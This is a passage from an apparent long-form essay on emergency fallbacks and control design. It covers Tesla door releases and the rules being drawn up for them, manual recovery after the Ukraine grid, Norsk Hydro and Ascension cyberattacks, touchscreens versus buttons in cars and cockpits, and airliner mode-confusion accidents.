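All Tesla models have mechanical releases for the front doors, though their design and position vary. Rear releases, where Tesla fits them, can be harder to find. Tesla's manuals have directed rear passengers in some Model Ys to lift a mat in the door pocket and pull the cable underneath, and rear passengers in the Model X to remove a speaker grille to reach the cable.

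The Model 3 manual explains and illustrates the front lever but cautions people to use it only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. Passengers who follow that advice never practise using the lever, and many passengers will not have read the manual. By contrast, anyone who opens a door with a conventional handle rehearses the emergency action and checks that the mechanism works. Some cars with electric latches keep this advantage by using one handle for both electric and mechanical release. A light pull operates the electric latch, and a longer or second pull releases the door mechanically.

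In 2023, a Tesla Model 3 owned by Kevin Clouse of Georgia lost power in a head-on crash and caught fire. *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles* (Hull, 2025) quotes his complaint, in which he said he did not know where the manual door release was. The front doors had a working release, as far as anyone has established, but Clouse climbed into the back and kicked out a rear window while the interior burned.

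### The deaths that Bloomberg counted

Bloomberg's *15 People Have Died in Crashes Where Tesla Doors Wouldn't Open* (2025) found at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents over about ten years. In each, occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire.

The reporters started with federal records of every fatal US crash involving a fire from 2012 to 2023, then searched for similar cases from 2024 and 2025 themselves. According to Centro's *At Least 15 People Have Died in Tesla Crashes* (2025), they used police and fire reports, autopsies, photographs, emergency calls and body-camera footage to reconstruct what happened after each crash. Jalopnik's *Tesla Door Malfunctions Have Led To 15 Deaths Following Crashes* reports that more than half of the deaths came after November 2024.

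The figure is strong evidence that the problem can kill, but it does not measure how many lives better releases would have saved. Some victims may have been unconscious or fatally injured, and a bad crash can jam any door by bending the frame. The count may also be too low, because it depends on someone having recorded that the doors would not open. The rise since late 2024 is also hard to interpret, because more Teslas are on the road and the reporters used a different method to find the recent cases.

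Osipov, in *15 people were killed in crashes involving jammed Tesla doors*, adds that these incidents were a small fraction of the hundreds of fatal electric-car crashes in the period. Their rarity is a weak defence of the design, though, because a visible mechanical handle is cheap and conventional cars have had one for decades. According to Hull, Bloomberg reported separately that people had raised safety concerns about electric handles with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, while the Model 3 was in development, and that he insisted on the design, with manual releases for when power was lost.

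### Why NHTSA refused one petition and granted another

In November 2025 Clouse petitioned NHTSA for a defect investigation of about 179,000 Model 3s from the 2022 model year. He argued that the mechanical release was neither accessible nor clearly identifiable, so the car violated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 206, the US rule on door locks and latches. The agency opened a review in December and denied the petition in July 2026.

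NHTSA gave two main reasons. Its databases contained only one complaint of this kind about these cars, which was Clouse's own. Standard 206 also sets no requirements for the location or labelling of an emergency release, because its purpose is to stop doors from flying open and throwing people out in a crash. NHTSA concluded that the evidence did not point to a likely safety defect and that new rules would be a better way to address the issue.

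The second reason is hard to fault, since a car cannot violate a requirement that does not exist. The first is weaker because people who die in a fire cannot file complaints, and those who never need the release have no reason to. The agency did accept, in the same summary, that a concealed release could prevent people from escaping a crash or fire.

At the same time, NHTSA granted a separate petition, received on 4 November 2025, for a new standard requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all motor vehicles. The petitioner, a California resident, wanted all cars sold from 2030 to have manual releases that occupants can find intuitively and that work after a complete electrical failure.

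Granting the petition only commits NHTSA to consider a rule. Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (2026) quotes Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, who thought the 2030 date was unlikely. The proposal was not on the agency's regulatory agenda for 2026, and Kurdock said other vehicle-safety rules had taken up to 15 years.

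The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Exit Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Robin Kelly of Illinois introduced in January 2026, would require every door in a car with electronic latches to have a manual release that works without power and is easy to find and intuitive to use. It would also require a way for rescuers to get in when the power is out. This second requirement addresses the Model Y problem, which better interior levers would not solve. NHTSA would have to issue a final rule within two years of enactment, and carmakers would have to comply within two years after that.

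TTNews' *House Panel Advances Bill on Electric Car Door Safety* reports that some members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supported the aim but wanted safety experts to set the technical standards. In May the committee passed the measure as part of a larger motor-vehicle bill. Consumer Reports (2026) expected that bill to become part of the law that funds US roads and transport, which is renewed every five years. In mid-July the House was not due to take up the transport law until after its August recess, according to Ogozalek (2026) in *Graves*. By late July neither chamber had passed the door measure. Even if it had become law that summer, carmakers could have had until 2030 to comply.

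### China's door-handle standard

China has moved faster, approving a mandatory standard, GB 48001-2026, on 28 January 2026. The first requirements apply from January 2027. Every side door must have a mechanical release both inside and outside. The doors must open by hand after a power failure, a severe collision or a battery fire (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*).

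The standard covers how visible the release is as well as how it works. *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles* (Monika, 2026) gives most of the standard's figures and dates.

| Subject | Requirement in GB 48001-2026 |
|---|---|
| Exterior handle | A mechanical release on each side door that opens it without tools after testing |
| Exterior strength | The handle must withstand a pull of at least 500 newtons |
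| Space for the hand | At least 60 × 20 × 25 millimetres |
| Interior handle | At least one independent mechanical release per door, in clear view, unobstructed and within a set reach |
| Interior markings | Permanent symbols and instructions of a minimum size |
| Interior strength | At least 200 newtons for non-electronic handles and 50 newtons for electronic buttons |
| New models | From 1 January 2027, except for the hand-space rules; all requirements from 1 January 2028 |
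| Models already approved | All requirements by 1 January 2029 |

The forces in the table are the loads the handles must withstand, not the pull needed to open the door. Five hundred newtons is roughly the weight of a 51-kilogram person, so a rescuer can pull hard without breaking the handle off. The space requirement matters because even an intact flush handle may give a gloved hand nothing to grip.

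The standard does not apply to cars already on the road, but Chinese recalls have since covered many of them. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of more than four million vehicles in China. Tesla's share was nearly 2.98 million, built between March 2019 and April 2026, according to Huang's *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (2026). The companies said in their notices that the interior mechanical releases were hard to identify and operate because they were too close in colour to the surrounding trim.

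The remedies include warning labels, more visible covers for the releases, and software that lowers the windows automatically after a crash. A label costs almost nothing and directly addresses the stated problem, though smoke or darkness could still hide it. The software gives people another way out that they don't have to find. But the windows need electricity to move, so a crash that cuts the power immediately could disable them as well as the doors.

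Chinese carmakers and regulators thus considered a recall justified for a feature much like the one NHTSA had declined to investigate a month earlier. The two countries differed over whether a release that occupants may fail to notice counts as a defect, not over the mechanism itself.

### Testing whether people can find the release

Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, now tests whether people can open a car's doors from inside when the power is out. Under its *Rescue & Extrication Test and Assessment Protocol* (2026), testers lock the doors of an undamaged car, disconnect the electrical supply, wait two minutes and try to open the doors from inside. The protocol accepts a mechanical handle that people also use every day, or a second control on the door if it is clearly visible and intuitive. It excludes cable loops, handles tucked under the armrest, devices behind removable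 covers and anything that requires a tool.

Testers also try to open the doors from outside after crash tests, pulling with up to 750 newtons. After the full-width frontal crash, they disconnect the low-voltage supply, wait five minutes and try a door they have not yet opened. Carmakers cannot pass this test by telling rescuers to connect another battery.

Euro NCAP's ratings are not law, and they give carmakers only a small incentive. Opening the doors from inside without power earns three of the 100 points in the post-crash assessment, and the exterior tests earn another six. Testers know they are looking for a release, which makes the task easier than it is for a frightened passenger in an unfamiliar car. A stronger test would seat people in a car they have never seen, cut the power without warning, and time their exit. In the hazard formula, a person's failure to find the release has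 the same effect as a broken release, so designers need to measure both.

### Running a power grid by hand

Keeping a power grid running without computers takes many people in many places. On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies took over the companies' control systems. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move across his screen and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect a substation to the lines it supplies. The attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers.

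The intruders also attacked the means of recovery. They wiped computers, disrupted backup power at control centres and flooded a call centre with calls. At some substations they overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands from the control room to the breakers, so operators could no longer close those breakers remotely, even after removing the intruders.

The breakers still had manual controls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the companies restored power within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took far longer. More than two months later, workers still had to travel to some breakers to operate equipment they had previously controlled from a desk.

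The attack influenced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which US Senators Angus King and Jim Risch first proposed in 2016. Its supporters argued that Ukraine's outage could have been much worse without the manual technology still in its grid, and that more automated American utilities might not recover so easily. They proposed using analogue devices, purpose-built controls and human operators to isolate the most important parts of the grid from digital attack.

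Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. It set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies to find weaknesses and test such defences. It did not require utilities to install analogue backups.

An attacker on a network cannot alter a device that has no software and no network connection, and the Ukrainian crews did recover by closing breakers by hand. But closing breakers is one of the simpler jobs on a grid. Operators must also continuously match supply to demand, and someone standing in a substation cannot see the state of the whole network. Analogue equipment also needs spare parts, maintenance and enough crews who have practised with it and can reach it.

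### Manual production at Norsk Hydro

On 19 March 2019, criminals used ransomware to encrypt files at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, and demanded payment for the key. Hydro refused to pay. It disconnected its plants from the infected network, switched some to manual operation to keep them running, and rebuilt its systems from backups.

The effects varied with the kind of work. Hydro's smelters kept producing with more manual work, since they cannot stop for long before the metal in them solidifies. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for customers depended much more on computers for its orders and production data, and it initially ran at about half its capacity. After a week, most of that division had recovered to between 70% and 80%, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill.

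Hydro put the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner (roughly 65 to 75 million dollars) for the first half of 2019. Manual operation did not prevent that loss, but without it the company would also have risked damage to its smelters. A plant's fallback may therefore need only enough capacity to protect the equipment and serve urgent orders, if the company can afford the lost production.

### Hospitals on paper

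Hospitals have less freedom to reduce their output because their patients still need treatment. Ascension, a Catholic health system with about 140 hospitals in the United States, discovered a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024. Staff lost access to electronic records and to some of the systems for ordering tests and medicines. They wrote notes and orders on paper, carried information between departments and postponed some appointments. Several hospitals diverted ambulances. Ascension finished restoring its electronic records on 14 June, more than five weeks later.

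Paper records preserved the basic functions but removed some of the computer checks. Nurses normally scan a patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose, and the computer warns them if the two do not match. In June 2024, KFF Health News reported a Kansas nurse's account of nearly giving a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because of confusing paperwork. An emergency doctor in Detroit described a patient who received a narcotic intended for someone else and ended up on a ventilator.

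These accounts cannot establish an error rate, since hospitals also make medication errors when their computers work. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota provided broader evidence by studying Medicare patients at American hospitals hit by ransomware. Patient numbers fell by 17% to 25% in the first week, and patients already in hospital when an attack began became more likely to die there. The researchers could not separate the effect of paper records from that of delayed tests, missing equipment and overstretched staff.

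Ascension reported a net loss of 1.1 billion dollars for the financial year that ended in June 2024 and attributed part of it to the attack. Many hospital plans for computer failures assume an outage of hours or a few days. In a five-week outage, staff need blank forms, recent printed lists of patients' medicines and allergies, people to carry results, and a second person to make the checks that the scanner used to make. Afterwards, someone must enter weeks of paper notes into the restored system, and a mistake in doing so can affect a patient's treatment long after the outage ends.

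## Physical controls and touchscreens

Many fallbacks rely on a physical control, such as a trim wheel, a door lever or a circuit breaker's handle. Newer machines tend to have fewer of these controls. Carmakers have moved heating, wipers and sometimes gear selection to touchscreens, and aircraft manufacturers have started to do the same with some cockpit functions. This matters in everyday use as well as in emergencies, because drivers take their eyes off the road to look at a screen.

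### What a lever or button provides

A direct physical input is a button, lever, stalk or dial dedicated to one function, such as the indicator stalk in most cars. The driver can find the stalk without looking because it stays in one place and has a recognisable shape. It resists a light touch, so resting a finger on it does not activate it. A firmer push moves it with a click, which confirms the action. In many cars it then stays up or down until the turn is over, so its position shows the current setting.

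All the controls on a flat touchscreen feel the same, and a user who searches for one by touch may activate something by accident. Some screens vibrate after a press, which confirms that the screen registered a touch but cannot guide the finger to the right spot beforehand. A screen can also display the current setting clearly, but only to someone who is looking at it.

RAA's *Why buttons are back*, an article from an Australian motoring club, explains that drivers learn a control's location, shape and resistance over time. This learning depends on the control staying in the same place. A menu can put a different function in the same place, and a software update can rearrange the menu. Controls outside the screen can move too. Tesla replaced the indicator stalk on several models with touch buttons on the steering wheel, according to newmobility.news' *Euro NCAP to punish manufacturers for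 excessive touchscreen controls*. The buttons move with the wheel, so a driver leaving a roundabout has to find them while it is turned.

The position of a control can also show what the automation is doing. When the automatic throttle on a Boeing airliner changes thrust, motors move the thrust levers, and the pilots can see and feel the change. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, the levers stay still while the automation changes thrust, so the pilots have to read the change from their displays.

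### What screens offer

One touchscreen can replace dozens of switches by showing different controls at different times. It can also offer controls that suit the task, such as a keyboard for typing an address or a map that the driver can drag. A dashboard with a separate button for every function of a modern car would also be hard to search.

Cost is another reason for using touchscreens. Vi Bilägare's *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds* (2022), from Sweden's biggest car magazine, explains that screens spare carmakers from developing, manufacturing and stocking buttons for years, and let them update functions later. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar motive. *Turbulent Touch*, by Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, notes that airliners stay in service for 20 to 30 years and that replacing hard-wired switches and their duplicate wiring can be prohibitively expensive.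 The weight saving can be small. *Mechanical device or touchscreen widget*, by Lanoix, Rawal and Doyon-Poulin (2023), cites Boeing data showing that replacing two ordinary displays with touchscreens on a 737 saves three pounds (1.4 kilograms).

One failed screen can disable every control on it. Cockburn and colleagues therefore consider a second input device necessary in a cockpit, such as a trackball, which the user rolls to move a pointer. With a trackball, pilots could still use the on-screen controls if the touch sensor failed, but not if the display went dark.

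### A comparison of twelve cars

In the summer of 2022, Vi Bilägare took 11 new cars to an airfield, along with a 2005 Volvo V70 that had no touchscreen. The drivers had time to get to know each car. They then drove at 110 km/h while doing four tasks:

- Turn on the heated seat, raise the temperature by two degrees and start the defroster.
- Turn on the radio and find a particular station.
- Reset the trip computer.
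- Dim the instrument lighting to its lowest level and turn off the centre display.

The distances below follow from the times, at about 30.6 metres per second.

| Car | Time for all four tasks | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo V70 (2005) | 10.0 s | 306 m |
| Dacia Sandero | 13.5 s | 413 m |
| Volvo C40 | 13.7 s | 419 m |
| Subaru Outback | 19.4 s | 593 m |
| Mercedes GLB | 20.2 s | 617 m |
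| Tesla Model 3 | 23.5 s | 718 m |
| Nissan Qashqai | 25.1 s | 767 m |
| Volkswagen ID.3 | 25.7 s | 785 m |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 26.7 s | 816 m |
| Seat Leon | 29.3 s | 895 m |
| BMW iX | 30.4 s | 929 m |
| MG Marvel R | 44.9 s | 1,372 m |

The old Volvo was fastest, but the Sandero and the C40 both have touchscreens and took less than four seconds longer. The slowest new car took over 31 seconds longer than the fastest new car, so the design of the screen mattered far more than whether a car had one. Vi Bilägare noted that neither the Sandero nor the C40 was overloaded with features. The BMW had more physical buttons than the Tesla but took seven seconds longer, and the magazine called the BMW's menus some of the most complicated ever designed.

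The Volkswagen and the Seat had touch-sensitive climate controls with no backlighting, so drivers couldn't see them at night. The magazine also photographed the same driver in each car and found that the driver had to lower their eyes by 56 degrees to see the bottom of one car's screen, compared with 20 degrees in the Mercedes.

The test timed whole tasks, so its figures overstate how long drivers looked away, since they could glance back at the road throughout. It also compared whole cars, and a car from 2005 has fewer functions to search through. One of the tasks was resetting the trip computer, which few people need to do at motorway speed. The result is good evidence that some new cars are much slower to operate than they need to be, but weaker evidence about buttons themselves.

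### Driving and tapping in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can record steering and eye movements as well as time. Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Touchscreens in Motion*, had 16 people drive through a simulated town with no other traffic while tapping targets on a tablet beside the steering wheel. In some runs they also repeated numbers they heard, either immediately or one or two numbers later, a task meant to occupy their memory.

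The experiment used Fitts's law, a standard formula for how long it takes to hit a target:

time = a + b × log₂(distance ÷ width + 1)

The constants a and b come from measurements of the person and device. The logarithm is the target's difficulty in bits. A button 10 mm wide and 120 mm away has a difficulty of 3.7 bits, and doubling its width reduces that to 2.8. Dividing difficulty by time gives a score in bits per second that combines speed and accuracy.

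| Measure | One task alone | Driving and tapping |
|---|---|---|
| Time per tap | 0.56 s | 1.14 s |
| Taps that missed | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| Speed and accuracy combined | 5.78 bits/s | 2.42 bits/s |
| Average sideways deviation of the car | 0.355 m | 0.406 m |

The figures for tapping alone come from a separate group of eight people, and the difference in misses could be due to chance. The car's average deviation rose by about 14%. The paper's summary gives the increase as 41.9%, but that figure matches the change in the standard deviation, which measures how much participants differed from one another.

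Without a memory task, each glance away from the road lasted 1.2 seconds on average, and 16% of glances exceeded NHTSA's recommended limit of two seconds. With the hardest memory task, the average fell to 0.89 seconds, but each tap took longer. Shen and colleagues warn that fewer long glances do not make a busy driver safer.

In 63% of taps without the memory task, drivers began reaching before they looked at the screen. Their hand then often hovered until they had found the target. Small or distant targets normally take longer to hit, but this effect almost disappeared while people were driving. Drivers therefore seem to have spent most of the extra time finding the target. A physical control that they can find by touch addresses this problem, though the experiment did not include one.

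*A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces to Driver Behaviors, Perception, and Cognition* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment by largely the same team, which tested whether larger buttons help. Twelve people drove at 30 mph while a voice told them which of 16 lettered buttons to press. The buttons appeared on one page of 16, two pages of eight or four pages of four, and were larger when a page had fewer of them.

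On the first page, the largest buttons were 0.35 seconds quicker to press than the smallest, but each further page added about a second. Averaged over all 16 buttons, a press took about 1.7 seconds with one page, 2.0 with two and 2.8 with four. Counting backwards in sevens added another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Large buttons therefore help with functions that fit on the first page, but swiping through several pages to reach a function takes more time than the larger buttons save.

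The researchers shuffled the buttons for each condition, so nobody could learn their positions. Practice does seem to help. Nord University's *New Publication* describes a simulator study of 60 drivers, some of whom first received brief training on the touchscreen. The trained group completed more tasks successfully, but the two groups were similar in speed and lane position. Drivers of hired or shared cars rarely get such training and lack the habits that make a familiar dashboard easy to use.

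### Touchscreens in turbulence

Aircraft vibration makes small touchscreen targets harder to hit. Cockburn and colleagues put a seat and a 21.5-inch touchscreen on a moving platform and compared three ways of selecting items under no, low and high vibration: bare touch, a trackball like those in many airliners, and touch through a transparent plastic stencil. The stencil had holes over the buttons, so participants could rest a hand on it without activating anything.

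Touch was faster than the trackball for tasks that needed little precision, even in heavy vibration. For precise pointing, touch was slower and less accurate, especially in heavy vibration. Moving and zooming a map was much faster by touch at every vibration level. The stencil did not make people faster, but it reduced errors on small targets in heavy vibration once the software ignored accidental finger lifts.

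A trackball still moves a pointer on a screen, so it isn't a fair substitute for a dedicated knob. Lanoix and colleagues had twenty people, only one of them a pilot, enter values such as speed and altitude using four touchscreen designs, two rotary knobs and a joystick. The participants did a tracking task at the same time, under a constant level of vibration.

On-screen number keypads were fastest for medium and large changes, with few errors, while knobs were fastest for small ones. This makes sense because typing a new altitude takes the same number of taps however far it is from the old one, but a knob needs more turning for a larger change. The keypads also took less effort, and people tracked more precisely while using them because they finished sooner. The study covered low to medium vibration, so it supports keypads for routine data entry more than for an emergency in severe turbulence.

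### The missing link to crashes

These experiments measured things that plausibly affect crashes, such as glances and lane-keeping, but not crash rates. The best-known evidence for that connection comes from a Virginia Tech study that recorded about 100 cars in everyday use for a year. It found that looking away from the road for a total of more than two seconds within a period of a few seconds roughly doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

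Some of the glances in Shen's simulator were that long. But drivers on real roads can wait for a quiet moment before using a screen, whereas the participants had to keep tapping. Crash records would not easily show how many crashes touchscreens cause, because cars with large screens tend to be newer and to have automatic braking, and police reports seldom record which control a driver was using. Badly designed touchscreens probably cause some crashes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

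### Fiat Chrysler's gear selector

The US Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers after the USS John S. McCain, which had touchscreen throttles, collided with a tanker in 2017. But physical controls can also mislead. Fiat Chrysler fitted a misleading electronic gear selector to the 2012–2014 Dodge Charger and Chrysler 300 and the 2014–2015 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

The selector looked like an ordinary automatic gear lever, but it sprang back to the centre after every movement, so its position was the same in Park, Reverse, Neutral and Drive. To shift from Drive to Park, the driver had to push it forward through several steps and then check an illuminated letter on the lever or the dashboard. A driver who did not push it far enough could leave the car in Reverse or Neutral while believing it was in Park.

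That false belief is mode confusion. As with the switches for Degani's cruise control, the driver could not tell from the lever's position which mode the car was in. The car sounded a chime and displayed a message if the driver opened the door with the engine running and the car out of Park. Some drivers got out anyway, and the car rolled into them or something else.

NHTSA concluded that the selector was not intuitive and gave drivers poor tactile and visual feedback. In April 2016, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.1 million vehicles worldwide and said the problem might have contributed to 41 injuries. The company had inspected vehicles involved in the incidents and found no equipment failure. By June, NHTSA had counted 266 crashes and 68 injuries. That month, the actor Anton Yelchin died when his Grand Cherokee, one of the recalled models, rolled down his driveway and pinned him against a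 gate. His family sued the company and later settled.

The remedy was software that shifts the car into Park if the driver opens the door in certain conditions. This made the mistake less dangerous without changing the lever. Such software also gives engineers a reason to choose a lever that returns to centre, because a lever that stays in Drive would show the wrong gear whenever the software selected Park, unless a motor moved it.

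### Euro NCAP's test of vehicle controls

Cars have become harder to operate, according to tests by ADAC, the German motoring club. Their average score for ease of use worsened from 2.3 in 2019 to 2.7 in 2025, on a scale where lower is better, according to heise online's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions*.

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has included controls in its safety ratings. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a direct physical input as a control that moves perceptibly when operated, is in an expected location, and can be found by touch with little or no looking. Euro NCAP may accept a control with no moving parts if it meets the other conditions and always responds, even to cold, wet or gloved fingers.

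The protocol matches the type of control to the function. These are the main requirements.

| Accepted control | Functions |
|---|---|
| Direct physical input only | Indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call, horn, manual wiping and washing, full beam, setting the speed for cruise control or the speed limiter, and switching between the two |
| Physical input, or a touch control that is always accessible | Front demister, mirrors, fog lights, switching driving assistance on or off, following distance, volume, temperature, windows, door locks |
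| Either of those, or a menu of at most two steps | Dipped headlights, rear demister, automatic wiper settings, air recirculation, heated seats and steering wheel |
| Voice command, with a dedicated button to start it and another way to do the task | Finding a song or radio station, calling a contact, entering a destination |

An always-accessible touch control on a screen must measure at least 10 by 10 mm, with at least 4 mm between it and the next one. The gap may be smaller if the controls are larger. Touch controls on the steering wheel can instead qualify by having ridges or similar features that the driver can feel and a physical boundary around each group.

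Ten millimetres is a modest requirement for touch targets. It is close to the largest target in Shen's experiment, where people missed about one tap in nine while driving. Lanoix and colleagues note that touchscreen errors become frequent when targets are smaller than 25 mm.

The definition also does not require a gear selector's position to show the gear, which is one advantage of a good lever. It requires the selector to move, feel distinct and be in the expected place, and Fiat Chrysler's selector would apparently have met it.

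### The points at stake

Controls are worth five of the 100 points in Safe Driving, one of four stages in the overall rating. Driving functions account for 2.5 points, and comfort and entertainment for the other 2.5. A car must pass every task in a group to earn that group's points, so a touch-only hazard light would lose the whole point that covers indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call and horn. All the functions that need a direct physical input are in the driving half, so a car with no such inputs for them would lose at most 2.5 points.

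Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets the Safe Driving score needed for five stars at 60% in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 80% after that. A car with no qualifying controls could still score 95%, but most cars also lose points elsewhere. Autotouring reports that the BMW iX3 earned five stars with 73% in this stage, so it would have met the 2026 threshold even with five points fewer. Losing those five points will matter more from 2028, when a car can lose only 20 points in the stage and still meet the threshold, compared with 40 in 2026.

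The scoring does not require physical controls for a top rating, but some accounts make the test sound stricter. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), from a European road-safety group, states that manufacturers must provide them to earn that rating. The group's argument that voluntary ratings cannot replace legislation is stronger.

The Euro NCAP plan that newmobility.news described covered only indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency calls. Euro NCAP has since added the gear selector, full beam and the speed setting for driving assistance, though the total is still five points.

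### China's draft rule

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has drafted a revision of GB 4094, the mandatory national standard on symbols for vehicle controls and indicators. The draft would require dedicated physical controls for 19 functions, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026).

The 19 include indicators, hazard lights, wipers and gear selection. heise online also lists the horn, driver assistance, windscreen heating, windows, emergency calls and a shutdown button for electric cars, and gives a minimum control size of one centimetre. The draft is stricter than Euro NCAP's protocol on some of these, since Euro NCAP accepts touch controls for windows and windscreen demisting.

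The case for the rule is stronger without the figures that Internet Info Agency attributes to foreign safety bodies. For example, it says NHTSA found that touch controls make drivers look away for eight seconds on average, compared with half a second for buttons, but it names no study. Eight seconds is unlikely to describe a single glance, since the average look away in Shen's simulator lasted 1.2 seconds.

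Early reports conflict on when the draft appeared. heise online described the requirements soon after China adopted its door-handle rule in January 2026, while Internet Info Agency reported the draft as newly released for public comment on 17 August. Both give July 2027 as the planned start, and according to the August report, that date applies to all newly built vehicles. If so, carmakers would have less than 11 months to change the interiors of cars already in production. Existing models have until 2029 to meet the door-handle rule, so the ministry may well allow more time in the final version of this draft.

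## How operators lose track of the mode

Most of the evidence on mode confusion comes from airliners, because their automation has many modes and their recorders preserve much of what the crew and the computers did. Pilots typically instruct the automation in two places. They dial single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, into a panel below the windscreen and press a button to select the mode for reaching them. They use a keyboard unit near their seats to program a whole route into the flight management system, a computer that can fly most of the journey. The mode annunciations, a row of abbreviations on the main flight display, show which modes are active.

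### The same digits with two meanings

On the Airbus A320, pilots set a descent with one knob and one small window. The number was an angle in degrees in one mode and a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute in the other, so a descent of 3.3 degrees looked almost the same in the window as one of 3,300 feet per minute. At approach speed, 3.3 degrees is only about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot who entered the digits for that angle while in vertical speed mode would descend about four times too fast.

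On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the approach. The crew planned to follow a landing beam to one end of the runway and then circle to land from the other. The controller expected a direct approach and warned that the crew's plan would mean a delay. The crew switched to the direct approach and accepted radar guidance to its start, but came out of the last turn left of the correct track.

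The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. He started the descent at the right place, in darkness and cloud, and the aircraft settled at a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. For the next minute both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway. The captain noticed the speed rising and, without asking why, extended the airbrakes. Sixteen seconds before impact he remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was already talking about the approach track. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 people.

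The commission could not establish what the crew believed, but it rated two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the only one that involves mode confusion, the crew thought the autopilot was in the angle mode, because they had forgotten to change modes or had pressed an identical button nearby. In the second, they knew that the vertical speed mode was active but dialled in "33" from memory of the briefing. The commission rated an equipment fault as not very probable.

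The panel showed the active mode, but in letters a third the size of the digits. The mode also appeared on the main display, where pilots had to look almost directly at the text to read it. That display did not show the selected rate of descent. The needle showing the actual rate stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and a pair of digits showed any higher rate. The commission estimated that this indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash.

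Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on the type. The FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), a translated chapter of the French report, adds that the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Such a system might have alerted the crew, whichever mistake they had made.

### Mode changes that the crew did not select

Indirect mode transitions also cause confusion. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can order a climb at a fixed vertical speed. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed moves out of its target range, the system switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

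Such a transition can also change what the pilot's next input does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, attribute a 1990 crash at Bangalore partly to this. An Indian Airlines A320 was close to an altitude the crew had selected earlier, so the autopilot had already switched to a mode for levelling off. When a pilot then selected a lower altitude, the system entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle and the aircraft held its speed by descending. The same selection made earlier would not by itself have started an open descent. The crew realised what was happening about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

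Pilots also arm modes in advance. An armed mode takes over only when its conditions are met. On many approaches, for instance, the crew arms a mode that will turn the aircraft onto the runway's radio beam when the aircraft reaches it. This saves work at a busy moment, but the crew has to remember both the mode and the conditions that activate it.

Similarly, a programmed descent on the 737-300 begins automatically at a calculated point, but only if the crew has also dialled a lower altitude into the panel. If they forget, the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude and slows down. This may surprise the crew many minutes after the omission.

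### Asiana 214 and the missing speed protection

Some modes lack a protection that pilots are used to having in others. The Boeing 777's autothrottle normally adjusts thrust to hold a selected speed, and in most conditions it switches itself on if the aircraft becomes too slow. In HOLD mode it does neither, and the thrust levers stay where the pilot puts them.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) is the official account. A controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up, and the aircraft ended up too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing,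 so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD.

The pilot believed that the autothrottle would still maintain 137 knots, but it was no longer controlling speed. The annunciation read HOLD, the levers were at idle and the display showed the airspeed falling. As the aircraft sank from too high to too low, it passed through the correct glidepath, so for a moment its height looked right. The Flight Safety Foundation describes such indications as deceptive. The speed fell to about 103 knots, and by the time the crew tried to make the aircraft climb, it no longer could. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

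The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that the pilots had inadvertently shut off the autothrottle. This is nearly right, but the autothrottle was still switched on, so checking the switch would not have revealed the problem.

The pilot flying had fewer than 45 hours on the 777 and was sitting beside an instructor. The NTSB's probable cause included his unintentionally turning off automatic speed control, the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late attempt to climb away. The NTSB also criticised Boeing's documentation for inadequately describing the autothrottle and autopilot.

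### Crew against autopilot at Nagoya

Subsystems that look separate can also affect each other. On the Airbus A300-600R, a pilot pushing the control column could hold the nose down with the elevators while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise it.

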